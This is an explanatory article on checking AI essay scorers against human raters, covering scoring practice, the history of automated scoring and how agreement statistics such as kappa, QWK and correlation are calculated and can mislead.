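# Validating AI scoring against human raters in education

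## What does it mean to check an AI scorer against human raters?

Automated scoring uses software to score students' written answers, from a two-sentence reply in a science test to a timed essay. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, and testing agencies have long used it alongside human markers in exams such as the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for graduate study. Here, "AI scorer" means any software that does this, from simple statistical formulas to large language models like those behind ChatGPT. A human rater is a person who scores the answers, such as a trained marker or a classroom teacher.

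Anyone who wants to use an AI scorer has to give students and teachers a reason to trust its scores, and the usual reason is that they agree with human raters' scores. To check this, developers run the AI scorer on answers that human raters have already scored and measure how often and by how much the two sets of scores differ. The value of this comparison depends a good deal on where the human scores came from.

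### How an essay gets its human score

Suppose an American tenth-grader has written a persuasive essay on whether libraries should take offensive books off their shelves. *ChatGPT vs. Machine Learning* (Kim, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) compared AI scorers using 1,800 essays written for this task. To score the essay, a rater needs a rubric, the written description of what earns each score. The rubric for this task runs from 1 to 6 and covers ideas, organisation, style and voice. An essay that explores the topic fully and moves smoothly from point to point gets a 6, while one with very few relevant ideas and little structure gets a 1. The rater weighs the four aspects together and gives a single score.

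Such wording leaves room for judgement, so raters train before they start. The same study had a second set of essays, about iPads in schools. For that set, seven research assistants scored six essays together and talked through their differences before scoring alone.

In a careful testing programme, two raters score each essay without knowing each other's scores. If one gives the library essay a 4 and the other a 3, many programmes accept the one-point gap. If the scores are 5 and 2, a third reader, usually more experienced, resolves the disagreement. ETS (2013), the American organisation that runs the GRE, explains that admissions and licensing tests typically use more than one rater and adjudicate discrepancies because human scoring has known limitations.

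The programme still has to combine the two scores into one. It can add them (7), average them (3.5) or replace both with an expert's score. Research data commonly use the sum or the average, according to Uto (2026) in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* A published copy of the library essays, *asap2*, has separate columns for the first rater's score, the second rater's score and the "resolved" score. The developer's choice of column affects how good an AI scorer looks. An average of two raters' scores contains less random error than either score alone, so the same AI scorer will usually agree better with the average.

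Much scoring has no second rater. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's examinations regulator Ofqual, Joanna Williamson (2026) describes a system in which time and cost rule out double marking every script. One marker's score normally stands unless a quality check or an appeal brings in someone else. When the exam board needs a reference score, it can use the mark of the principal examiner, the senior person responsible for the exam paper. Williamson points out that a marker can be accurate or inaccurate when the only right answer is "oxygen", but an essay may have several legitimate marks, so comparing a score with the principal examiner's measures agreement with one experienced person.

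### Three kinds of AI scorer

The oldest kind of AI scorer uses text features that its designers choose by hand, such as the essay's length, the rarity of its vocabulary, and the number of spelling errors. Some scorers use more than a thousand features. Human raters first score a sample of essays. A statistical procedure then finds the feature weights that bring the weighted total closest to the human scores, and the developers test the result on a separate set of scored essays. In the simpler versions, an expert can trace any score back to its features, and the same essay always gets the same score. Williamson points out that designers face an awkward choice, because a feature such as length may raise agreement with human raters even though the test is not meant to measure it.

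Fine-tuned language models do not use hand-chosen features. Developers take a model such as Google's BERT, which has already been trained on a very large body of text, and train it further on human-scored answers until its outputs come close to the human scores. Nobody specifies what in the text should affect the score, and even experts cannot easily tell afterwards what did. These models need human raters at least as much as feature-based ones do, because they still tend to work best on the question whose answers they were trained on. This is an obstacle for examination boards that set new questions every year and so have no scored answers to train on. The model can also reproduce any bias in the raters' scores.

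A developer using a prompted large language model gives it the rubric, the student's answer and perhaps a few scored examples, and asks for a score. Much of the appeal of this kind of scorer is that it needs no human scores for training and one model can score many tasks. However, the same essay may get a different score on a second run. One remedy, described by Kim and colleagues, is to repeat the prompt several times and combine the results. Bias can also come from the model's original training text, which schools and examination boards do not control.

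All three kinds of scorer still need to be checked against human raters, but agreement means something slightly different for each. Developers fit the first two kinds to human scores, so high agreement on new essays mainly shows that the scorer learned to imitate the raters. A prompted model has not been fitted this way, so its agreement with raters is arguably more informative. This advantage shrinks if the developer keeps rewriting the prompt until agreement rises, then reports the agreement on those same essays.

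### Reading a cross-table

The simplest way to compare human and AI scores is with a cross-table, which groups answers by human score in rows and by AI score in columns. Here is an invented example with 50 short answers scored from 0 to 2.

| | AI score 0 | AI score 1 | AI score 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human score 0** | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| **Human score 1** | 1 | 20 | 2 | 23 |
| **Human score 2** | 1 | 5 | 9 | 15 |
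| **Total** | 10 | 29 | 11 | 50 |

The two scores match on 37 of the 50 answers, counted along the diagonal from top left to bottom right (8, 20 and 9). They differ by one point on another 12. The remaining answer, in the bottom left corner, got full marks from the human rater and zero from the AI scorer. The totals in the margins show that the human raters gave the middle score 23 times and the AI scorer gave it 29 times, so the AI scorer used the top and bottom of the scale less often. Every common agreement statistic reduces a table like this to one number and loses some of this detail.

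A programme with two human raters can draw up the same table for them, but McCaffrey and colleagues, in scoring guidelines written for ETS in 2022 and cited by Williamson, warn against reading the two tables in the same way. Two human raters differ mostly because of their individual idiosyncrasies. These also contribute to differences between a human rater and an AI scorer, but there may also be a systematic difference that recurs in every essay of a certain type.

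### True score, reliability and validity

Separating those causes requires some idea of the score an essay should have received. Measurement specialists use the true score, which is the average the essay would receive from a very large number of comparable human raters. If a thousand trained raters read the library essay and gave it an average of 3.6, its true score would be about 3.6. A single rater's 4 is then the true score plus an error of 0.4, which might come from tiredness or a misread sentence. Nobody can observe a true score directly, but two independent scores per essay are enough to estimate how large the errors tend to be.

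Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of scores (their average squared distance from the mean) that comes from differences in true scores rather than from rater error. If the variance is 3 for the true scores and 1 for the errors, reliability is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Averaging two raters whose errors are independent halves the error variance and raises reliability to 3 out of 3.5, or about 0.86. Reliability is a property of a set of scores, not of the raters, so the same raters making errors of the same size will produce less reliable scores for a class whose essays are much alike.

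*Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020) defines scores as valid if they "actually measure the skill that the test developer designed the test to measure". That skill or body of knowledge is called the construct. A program that only counted words would be perfectly consistent but a poor measure of writing. Human raters can also share a bias. If nearly all of them favour long essays, that preference is part of the true score, because the true score is only an average of the scores raters give.

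Williamson concludes from earlier work on essay scoring that a testing agency whose only evidence is agreement with human raters can claim only that its AI scorer predicts human scores. The agency would need other evidence to claim that the scorer complements human scores, improves on them, or replicates the way raters work.

### Why agreement became the standard test

Human scorers disagreed about the quality of essays before AI scorers existed. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani recount a 1961 study in which Diederich and colleagues asked 53 readers, among them academics, lawyers, editors and business executives, to sort student essays by merit. The readers got no criteria and were told to trust their own taste. Analysis of 300 essays revealed five schools of thought among the readers, which prioritised ideas, form, flavour, mechanics or wording. Findings like these led to general scoring criteria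 and eventually to rubrics.

Ellis Page, who began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in 1964, concluded that nobody understood how people judge essays well enough to program the process, so he tried to imitate its results instead. His 1967 paper, *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, calls the qualities that interest a human judge "trins" and the measurable stand-ins for them "proxes". For example, aptness of word choice is a trin, and the proportion of uncommon words is a prox for it. A computer extracted 30 proxes from each of 272 high-school essays, and a regression weighted them to predict the judgements of at least four teachers. The best predictors included average word length, variation in word length and the number of common words, which counted against the writer.

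The test that followed set the pattern for the field. Page fitted the weights on 138 essays and applied them to 138 others. A table headed "Which One is the Computer?" gave the correlations among five judges, four human and one computer, labeled only A to E. The correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, where 1 would mean that two judges' scores rose and fell exactly together. Page concluded that the five were indistinguishable for practical purposes, but acknowledged that the program largely ignored word order. This was a clear early sign that a scorer can match human raters while using a very different method.

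Measuring agreement with human raters was also practical for test providers. Large programmes already paid for two human scores per essay, so they had the data for a comparison, and the human raters set a modest standard. Education Week (1995) reported an argument by Page and the researcher Nancy Petersen that two judges' scores typically correlate at only about 0.50 or 0.60, and that adding more judges often costs too much. By then Page was working with ETS on essays from its tests for new teachers. Other systems followed in the late 1990s, including e-rater from ETS and the Intelligent Essay Assessor, which also analysed content.

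The field lacked a large body of scored answers that anyone could use until the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP) of 2012, funded by the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, supplied one. According to Morgan, Shermis and colleagues in *ASAP Case Study*, the aim was to show what existing products could do and to speed up new work on scoring for state education departments. Kaggle, which hosted the competition, reports in its case study *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation* that the first phase used more than 22,000 essays of 150 to 550 words and the second used more than 27,000 short answers of around 50 words. The short-answer phase carried a $100,000 prize, and Getting Smart's *Hewlett Foundation Launches Prize for Short Answer Scoring* presented it as a way to move state tests beyond multiple choice.

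The library essays are ASAP's second essay set. The contestants' task was to reproduce the scores that human experts had given. Critics have disputed what a parallel trial of commercial systems showed, but the contest's data and task became a standard benchmark. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, report that most researchers still treat agreement with human scores as the benchmark, usually measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

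### What the score is for

How much evidence an AI scorer needs depends on how people use its scores. The answer in the corner of the cross-table got a 2 from the human rater and a 0 from the AI scorer. If the AI score is feedback on a classroom draft, the teacher can overrule it and little harm follows. Page had this use in mind when he hoped to relieve English teachers of some of their marking. For this use, whether students write better afterwards matters more than agreement, and Beigman Klebanov and Madnani found the research on that inconclusive in 2020.

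If the AI score is used to check a human score, the answer with the two-point gap goes to a second human rater. The AI scorer's mistake takes some staff time, and the student probably never hears of it. This protection is only partial, because the five answers with a human 2 and an AI 1 might not trigger a review. It also depends on the order of scoring. Williamson notes that a human who reviews an existing AI score may anchor on it or approve it without proper scrutiny, and that having the human and the AI score in parallel avoids this problem. Some programmes go further and use the AI as one of two scorers, averaging its score with the human's, so the AI score directly affects the result.

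If the AI score is the only score, the student gets a 0 and there is no second score to reveal the mistake. Bennett and Zhang, cited by Williamson, hold that an AI score needs more support when it is the only score than when it checks a human score, and more still when it largely determines the student's final result. According to Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, as of 2020 the Pearson Test of English used only automated scoring for its essays, while the GRE and the Test of English as a Foreign Language combined it with a human score. England does not allow AI-only scoring in regulated qualifications because, Ofqual (2026) states, using AI as the sole means of awarding marks fails its requirement for human judgement. Ofqual revised its policy paper on AI in July 2026, but said its regulatory approach "remains the same", as reported in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial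 intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children.

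## How are the agreement statistics calculated, and what does each one show?

One cross-table is enough to calculate all the common agreement statistics. Table A is an invented example in which a human rater and an AI scorer each scored the same 200 essays from 0 to 3.

**Table A**

| | AI score 0 | AI score 1 | AI score 2 | AI score 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human score 0** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
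| **Human score 1** | 5 | 60 | 15 | 0 | 80 |
| **Human score 2** | 0 | 20 | 55 | 5 | 80 |
| **Human score 3** | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Total** | 15 | 90 | 82 | 13 | 200 |

The AI scorer matched the human on 133 essays. It scored 30 essays one point higher than the human did and 37 essays one point lower. No essay got scores two or three points apart.

### Exact and adjacent agreement

Exact agreement is the share of essays on the diagonal of the table:

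exact agreement = (10 + 60 + 55 + 8) / 200 = 133 / 200 = 66.5%

A teacher or parent can understand this figure without training. However, it counts a three-point miss the same as a one-point miss, and it includes matches that would have happened by chance. It also tends to fall as a scale gets longer, because there are more ways to miss.

Adjacent agreement also counts the essays on which the scores differ by one point:

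adjacent agreement = (133 + 67) / 200 = 100%

Agreement within one point makes some sense as a measure on a long scale, but on a short scale high values are nearly automatic. In Table A, a program that gave every essay a 1 would be within a point of the human score on 180 of the 200 essays, or 90%. Randomly reassigning the AI scorer's own scores among the essays would give about 84% on average.

This matters when reading vendors' claims. In November 2026 CoGrader, a company that sells an AI essay grader to teachers, announced that its scores came within one point of the official score on 98.3% of 1,764 answers to Texas's state tests (STAAR). The press release, EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader's Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026), breaks the figure down into 99.7% for short answers and 96.0% for essays. These percentages imply that roughly six in ten answers were short.

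The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) lists the scale for those short answers as 0–1 in the writing section and 0–2 in reading, science and social studies. Two scorers using a 0–1 scale cannot differ by more than a point. On a 0–2 scale, a program that gave every answer a 1 would be within a point of the human score 100% of the time, slightly better than CoGrader's 99.7%. The essay figure is more informative because essays can earn up to five points (three for ideas and organisation, two for language conventions).

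CoGrader's chief executive, Gil Flores, defends the one-point margin as the state agency's own standard for two human raters. But the agency requires more of its own scoring engine, which must agree with human raters as often as they agree with each other and produce a similar distribution of scores. CoGrader's exact agreement of 80.4% is better evidence, and the company compares it with 63% to 75% for pairs of trained Texas raters. However, the test answers came from the state's released scoring guides and rater-training materials. Texas educators choose the anchor answers used in training as clear examples of a score, so these answers are probably easier to score than ordinary student work. CoGrader also uses the released guides to calibrate its grader, so some test answers may have been used for calibration unless the company kept the two sets separate.

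The gap between exact agreement and agreement within one point is easier to see on a longer scale. In a 2024 study led by Tamara Tate of the University of California, Irvine, ChatGPT came within one point of the human score on 89% of a batch of 943 essays, according to The Hechinger Report. It matched the human score exactly only about 40% of the time, while pairs of human raters matched each other about half the time. FutureEd reports that Tate advises school leaders to ask vendors for both rates.

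### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the two scorers kept their own score distributions but scored independently.

In Table A, the human gave a 1 to 40% of the essays and the AI scorer gave a 1 to 45%. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, both would give a 1 to the same essay 0.40 × 0.45 = 18% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.75% for a score of 0, 16.4% for a 2 and 0.65% for a 3, so total chance agreement is 35.8%. Then:

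kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
= (0.665 − 0.358) / (1 − 0.358) = 0.48

The AI scorer's agreement with the human raters is just under halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a negative kappa means it is worse.

Kappa counts only exact matches, so, like exact agreement, it ignores the size of an error. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, object that its correction for chance agreement removes too much, because trained raters do not guess on every essay. The size of the correction also depends on how the scores are distributed, which is a problem when most students get similar scores. Alternatives such as Gwet's AC1 estimate chance agreement differently.

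### Weighted kappas

A weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, takes the size of each disagreement into account. It gives every essay a penalty and compares the average penalty with the one expected by chance:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed average penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

In linear weighted kappa, the penalty is the number of points between the two scores. In quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), it is that number squared, so one three-point difference adds as large a penalty as nine one-point differences. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) divides each penalty by the largest possible one, as published formulas often do. This doesn't change kappa, because the divisor cancels.

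Every miss in Table A is a one-point miss, and one squared is still one. The observed average penalty is therefore 67 / 200 = 0.335 under both schemes. The chance penalty comes from pairing every human score with every AI score in proportion to how often each occurs. It averages 0.812 points, or 1.18 squared points:

linear weighted kappa = 1 − 0.335 / 0.812 = 0.59

QWK = 1 − 0.335 / 1.18 = 0.72

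The same 67 errors produce a kappa of 0.48, 0.59 or 0.72, depending on which kappa is used. QWK is highest because random pairing would produce many two-point and three-point misses, and squaring penalizes these heavily, so an AI scorer that makes frequent small errors looks good by comparison. A widely used scale of verbal labels, which Doewes and colleagues reproduce, calls the first two values "moderate" agreement and the third "substantial", so these labels mean little unless the reader knows which kappa they describe.

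QWK is the most common measure in studies of large language models as essay scorers, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of that research. It is appealing because it penalizes large errors more heavily, and a student who deserves a 3 is harmed much more by a 0 than by a 2. But QWK can hide frequent small errors, and it sometimes moves in the opposite direction to plain kappa. Doewes and colleagues trained a scorer on the first ASAP essay set using either the average or the sum of the two human scores. Using the sum raised QWK from 0.71 to 0.78 but lowered plain kappa from 0.53 to 0.35, even though the human raters' scores were the same. A sum has more possible values than a rounded average, so exact matches become rarer while most misses stay small relative to the range.

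On scales with a middle score, QWK can also stay the same when exact agreement rises. Suppose two scorers use a 0–2 scale. They agree on eight 0s and eight 2s, and differ by one point on another eight essays, with the disagreements spread evenly around the middle score. If they also agree on sixteen 1s, exact agreement is 80% and QWK is 0.80. If they agree on 176 1s instead, exact agreement rises to 96% but QWK is still 0.80. Linear weighted kappa rises from 0.73 to 0.79. For reasons like this, *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (2012) recommends the linear version to anyone who wants to report a single index.

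### Correlation

Pearson's correlation, *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It depends on the covariance, which is calculated by multiplying each essay's two differences, the human score minus the human average and the AI score minus the AI average, and then averaging the products. The covariance is high when the essays that the human scored above average are also the ones that the AI scored above average.

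r = covariance / (human standard deviation × AI standard deviation)

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. In Table A, the human scores have an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.650, the AI scores have an average of 1.465 and a variance of 0.529, and the covariance is 0.4225. So:

r = 0.4225 / √(0.650 × 0.529) = 0.72

Correlation is high when an AI scorer puts essays in roughly the right order with roughly the right gaps between them, even if the scores themselves are wrong. If the AI scorer in Table A added a point to every score, even where that exceeded the rubric's maximum of 3, the correlation would still be 0.72, but exact agreement would fall from 66.5% to 18.5% and QWK from 0.72 to 0.40. Yannakoudakis and Cummins therefore prefer measures of agreement to measures of association such as correlation. They also note that correlation tends to be higher when the scores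 vary more, so correlations from different groups of students are hard to compare.

Correlation is still useful. If an AI scorer rates every essay one point too high, a developer can subtract a point from each score, but no simple adjustment will fix a scorer that puts essays in the wrong order. A high correlation with a low QWK therefore suggests that recalibration may help.

### Standardised mean difference

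The standardised mean difference (SMD) is designed to catch the shift that correlation misses. It is the AI average minus the human average, divided by a standard deviation:

SMD = (1.465 − 1.5) / 0.808 = −0.04

The minus sign means that the AI scorer is slightly harsher than the human. The divisor here is the human standard deviation, as in RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for ETS's software for evaluating AI scorers. For two human raters, *Evaluation Metrics* pools their standard deviations instead. Pooling in Table A would give −0.05. The difference is trivial here, but it grows when one scorer uses much less of the scale than the other, so the divisor should be reported with any published SMD.

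SMD is useful for checking whether switching to AI scoring would raise or lower results overall. It doesn't measure accuracy for individual students, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The AI scorer in Table A gave 30 points too many and 37 too few, a net loss of only seven points across 200 essays. Shuffling the AI scores randomly among the essays would not change SMD.

Real scorers show the same pattern. Hua, Jiao and Song compared several language models with two certified raters on 30 emails written by American college students learning Chinese, scored from 0 to 6. Gemini 1.5, a Google model since superseded, averaged 3.60, close to the first rater's 3.73, but its QWK with that rater was only 0.44. OpenAI's o1 scored much more harshly, averaging 3.10, but its QWK was 0.66. Thirty emails are too few to rank the models, but they show that a model whose average is closer to a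 rater's can agree less with that rater on individual scores. Tate's team also found no difference between human and ChatGPT scores across a whole population of essays, but ChatGPT was less accurate for individual students.

The next table compares Table A with three deliberately bad versions of its AI scorer. The shuffled values are averages over many shuffles.

| | Table A | Add 1 to every AI score | Shuffle the AI scores | Score every essay 1 |
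|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 66.5% | 18.5% | 36% | 40% |
| Adjacent agreement | 100% | 85% | 84% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | −0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| QWK | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | undefined |
| SMD | −0.04 | 1.19 | −0.04 | −0.62 |

Adjacent agreement stays above 80% for all three. The correlation in the last column is undefined because its formula divides by the standard deviation, which is zero when scores never vary.

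### The identity behind QWK

QWK responds both to the shift that correlation misses and to the scrambling that SMD misses. Rewriting the formula in terms of averages and variances shows why. Let H be the human score and M the AI (machine) score.

For any set of numbers, the average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average. Applied to the differences between the two scores, this gives:

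mean of (H − M)² = variance of (H − M) + (mean H − mean M)²

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so:

mean of (H − M)² = var H + var M − 2 × cov(H, M) + (mean H − mean M)²

This is QWK's observed penalty. The chance penalty is what the same expression would be if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Their covariance would then be zero, and the third term would disappear. Dividing the observed penalty by the chance penalty and subtracting from 1 gives the identity:

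**QWK = 1 − mean of (H − M)² / [var H + var M + (mean H − mean M)²]**

In words, QWK is 1 minus the mean squared difference, divided by the sum of the two variances and the squared difference in means. For Table A:

QWK = 1 − 0.335 / (0.650 + 0.529 + 0.001) = 0.72

The right-hand side is Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, which Lin introduced in 1989 for continuous measurements. For whole-number scores, it equals QWK exactly if the variances are calculated by dividing by the number of essays, as RSMTool does, rather than by that number minus one. Uto treats the match as a close approximation. The formula also works for unrounded scores, so a developer can calculate QWK for an AI scorer that gives scores such as 2.4.

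Uto writes the same quantity as the correlation multiplied by a factor:

QWK = r × [2 × SD of H × SD of M] / [var H + var M + (mean H − mean M)²]

The factor equals 1 when the two scorers have the same average and the same spread, and is smaller otherwise. QWK therefore cannot exceed a positive correlation. MedCalc's *Concordance correlation coefficient*, a guide to statistical software, describes the correlation as the measure of precision and the factor as the measure of accuracy. In Table A the factor is 0.994, so QWK and the correlation both round to 0.72.

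Splitting QWK this way helps diagnose a poor result. In the study by Hua, Jiao and Song, Gemini 1.5's scores had a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 1.11 for the first human rater's. Putting the published averages and standard deviations into the formula gives a factor of about 0.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.50. Gemini's narrow range of scores lowered QWK somewhat, but most of the shortfall came from the weak correlation, so recalibration alone would have raised QWK only to about 0.50.

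The identity also shows that QWK measures errors relative to the spread of scores. In an example from Doewes and colleagues, one rater scores three essays 1, 2 and 3, and the other scores them 2, 1 and 3, which gives a QWK of 0.50. If both raters give the last essay a 4 instead of a 3, QWK rises to just under 0.79. The two disagreements are unchanged, but the scores are more spread out, so the denominator is larger. A QWK from a class of very mixed ability is therefore not comparable with one from a class whose essays are similar.

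### Intraclass correlation, Krippendorff's alpha and Bland–Altman limits

Some studies report other measures, particularly when they have more than two raters or a long scale. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates the reliability of scores, whether they come from two human raters or from a human and an AI. It suits scores that are close to continuous, such as a total out of 15.

Different versions of the ICC can give very different values. Versions that measure absolute agreement count a constant shift between raters as an error, while versions that measure consistency ignore it. Both come to 0.72 for Table A. If the AI scorer added a point to every score, the consistency version would stay at 0.72 and the absolute version would drop to 0.40, almost exactly as correlation and QWK would, respectively. If a study doesn't name the version it used, readers can't tell whether its ICC accounts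 for such a shift.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same general form as weighted kappa, 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The main difference is that alpha calculates expected disagreement from all the raters' scores pooled together, while weighted kappa uses a separate distribution for each rater. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some of them did not score every essay, so it suits a school that divides marking among a team. With squared differences, alpha for Table A is again 0.72.

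*Exposía* (2026), a study of teaching and assessing research proposals and peer feedback, reports alpha, correlation and mean bias. It also reports a measure with no chance correction, on the grounds that chance-corrected measures can mislead when scores are heavily skewed. This measure penalises squared differences relative to the range of the scale. It would give Table A 0.96, but it would also give 0.90 to the program that scores every essay 1, so even a useless scorer can get a high value.

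Bland–Altman limits describe the errors in points on the original scale. The calculation takes the average difference between the two scores, then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard deviations of the differences:

limits of agreement = mean of (M − H) ± 1.96 × standard deviation of (M − H)

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between the limits. For Table A the limits are −1.17 and 1.10, which tell us little because the only differences are −1, 0 and 1. The method is much more useful on a scale with many score points.

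*Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) calculated limits of agreement for 930 written answers from three university courses, each scored out of 15 by two instructors and by ChatGPT. On average, ChatGPT scored only 0.10 points below the mean of the two instructors, but the limits ran from −4.25 to 4.05 points. If the instructors' mean score for an answer was 9, ChatGPT could plausibly have given it anything from about 5 to 13.

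The two instructors' average scores differed by 0.65 points, so comparing averages would have made ChatGPT appear to match the instructors better than they matched each other. But the typical gap on a single answer was 1.35 points between the instructors and 1.60 between ChatGPT and their mean, even though an average of two human scores is an easier target. Kim, Lee and Lee then fitted a simple linear correction for each course on 70% of the answers and tested it on the rest. The typical gap fell from 1.62 to 1.22 points, but the ICC, which rose only from 0.774 to 0.782, barely reflected this improvement.

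### What Table A's summary figures hide

The AI scorer in Table A looks fairly good overall, with a QWK of 0.72, no error larger than a point and an average almost identical to the human's, but it agreed with the human less often on the strongest and weakest essays. Of the 20 essays the human gave a 3, the AI scorer gave only 8 a 3 and the other 12 a 2. It matched the human's score on 10 of the 20 weakest essays and on 72% of those in the middle. The middle essays make up four-fifths of the table, so they dominate every summary figure.

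This is a mild case of score compression, the tendency to give too few very high and very low scores. The human gave the two extreme scores 40 times, and the AI scorer gave them 28 times. SMD cannot detect this, because marking strong essays down and weak essays up leaves the average almost unchanged.

Suppose a second AI scorer gives all 20 of the best essays a 3 but marks down 12 more of the essays that the human scored 2 than the first scorer does. The two scorers' results are otherwise identical. Exact agreement stays at 66.5%, adjacent agreement at 100%, and the average score at 1.465. Kappa rises from 0.48 to 0.49 and QWK from 0.72 to 0.74, differences that most readers would dismiss as noise. If a school admits students to an advanced writing course on a score of 3, the first scorer excludes 12 of the 20 students the human rater would have admitted, while the second excludes none of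 them. The school cannot tell the two scorers apart if the developer publishes only the summary figures.

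## Why do agreement statistics mislead when most students get similar scores?

Suppose two raters mark the same 200 answers as pass or fail and agree on 180 of them. If each rater passes half of the answers, Cohen's kappa is 0.80. If each passes 90%, kappa is only 0.44, even though the raters still disagree on 20 answers.

Lopsided scores are common in schools, where nearly everyone may pass a basic competency test and most answers to a routine question may earn the same middle score. An AI scorer tested on such answers can match the human rater most of the time and still get a poor kappa or QWK. Its developer will be tempted to blame the statistic, sometimes correctly.

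### The kappa paradox

The drop from 0.80 to 0.44 comes entirely from the correction for chance.

| | Both pass | Both fail | Raters disagree | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Half of answers pass** | 90 | 90 | 20 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| **90% of answers pass** | 170 | 10 | 20 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |

If two raters each passed half of the answers at random, they would agree 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the time. Raters who actually agree 90% of the time are then 40 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 50. If each passed 90% of the answers at random, they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so the same 90% agreement is only 8 points above chance, out of a possible 18.

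Feinstein and Cicchetti drew attention to this paradox in 1990 (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014, *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*). Kappa can even fall below zero. If two raters both pass 90 answers out of 100 and disagree about the other ten, their agreement is 90% and their kappa is −0.05.

Feinstein and Cicchetti also described a less famous paradox, which matters for AI scorers that are too harsh or too lenient. If two raters agree on 60 answers out of 100 and each passes 60, kappa is 0.17. If they still agree on 60 but one passes 60 and the other only 30, kappa rises to 0.26, because raters with different pass rates would agree less often by chance. An AI scorer that fails far too many students can therefore get a higher kappa than one with the right pass rate.

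Byrt and colleagues proposed in 1993 that researchers report two figures alongside kappa so readers can see both effects. The prevalence index is the share of answers that both raters pass minus the share that both fail. It is 0 for the even classes above and 0.80 for the lopsided ones. The bias index is the difference between the raters' pass rates. Shankar and Bangdiwala say that researchers often don't report several indices together like this.

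A lower kappa doesn't necessarily mean worse marking, because kappa also falls when most answers deserve the same score. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, worked out kappa for two raters who are equally accurate on good and bad answers and whose mistakes are unrelated. If each is right 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of answers, however many deserve to pass. But Gwet's formula gives a kappa of 0.81 when half of the answers deserve to pass, 0.61 when 90% do and 0.14 when 99% do.

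### The same errors on a longer scale

QWK has the same weakness. Table B shows another invented set of 200 essays. The AI scorer makes the same 67 one-point errors as in Table A, in the same cells, but most of its agreements with the human rater are on a score of 1.

**Table B**

| | AI score 0 | AI score 1 | AI score 2 | AI score 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human score 0** | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
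| **Human score 1** | 5 | 110 | 15 | 0 | 130 |
| **Human score 2** | 0 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 45 |
| **Human score 3** | 0 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| **Total** | 7 | 140 | 47 | 6 | 200 |

Exact agreement is still 66.5% and adjacent agreement is still 100%, but QWK falls from 0.72 to 0.57, plain kappa from 0.48 to 0.31, and the correlation from 0.72 to 0.58.

The identity behind QWK, which divides the mean squared difference by the two variances plus the squared gap between the averages, shows where the loss comes from:

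Table A: QWK = 1 − 0.335 / (0.650 + 0.529 + 0.001) = 0.72

Table B: QWK = 1 − 0.335 / (0.458 + 0.322 + 0.001) = 0.57

The errors and the gap between the human and AI averages are the same as before, but the variances are smaller because the essays are more alike. To reach 0.72 on essays this similar, the AI scorer would have to cut its one-point errors from 67 to about 44.

QWK also depends on where the scores bunch. Suppose the raters agreed on score 3 for 110 essays and on score 1 for only one, instead of the reverse. Exact agreement is still 66.5%, but QWK rises to 0.78, higher than in Table A. The variances grow because the large group of essays is now at the top of the scale, far from many of the others.

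### What happened to a real scorer's QWK

Doewes and colleagues ran a similar exercise on a model trained on the fourth ASAP essay set, which has scores from 0 to 3. The model matched the human score on 66% of essays, and its QWK was 0.765. They then altered the cross-table in stages, moving agreements from other scores to score 1 and leaving the disagreements unchanged. By the last stage, QWK had fallen to 0.599, but exact agreement was still 66%. A developer who required a QWK of at least 0.70, a common pass mark, would have accepted the original model and rejected the altered version.

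Next, they took the altered table and swapped two cells on its diagonal, one holding 1,000 essays and the other 5. QWK rose from 0.599 to 0.855 because the penalty expected by chance went from about 0.95 to 2.6 squared points, while the average penalty stayed at about 0.38. In an earlier version of the table, swapping cells of 900 and 35 raised QWK from 0.665 to 0.853.

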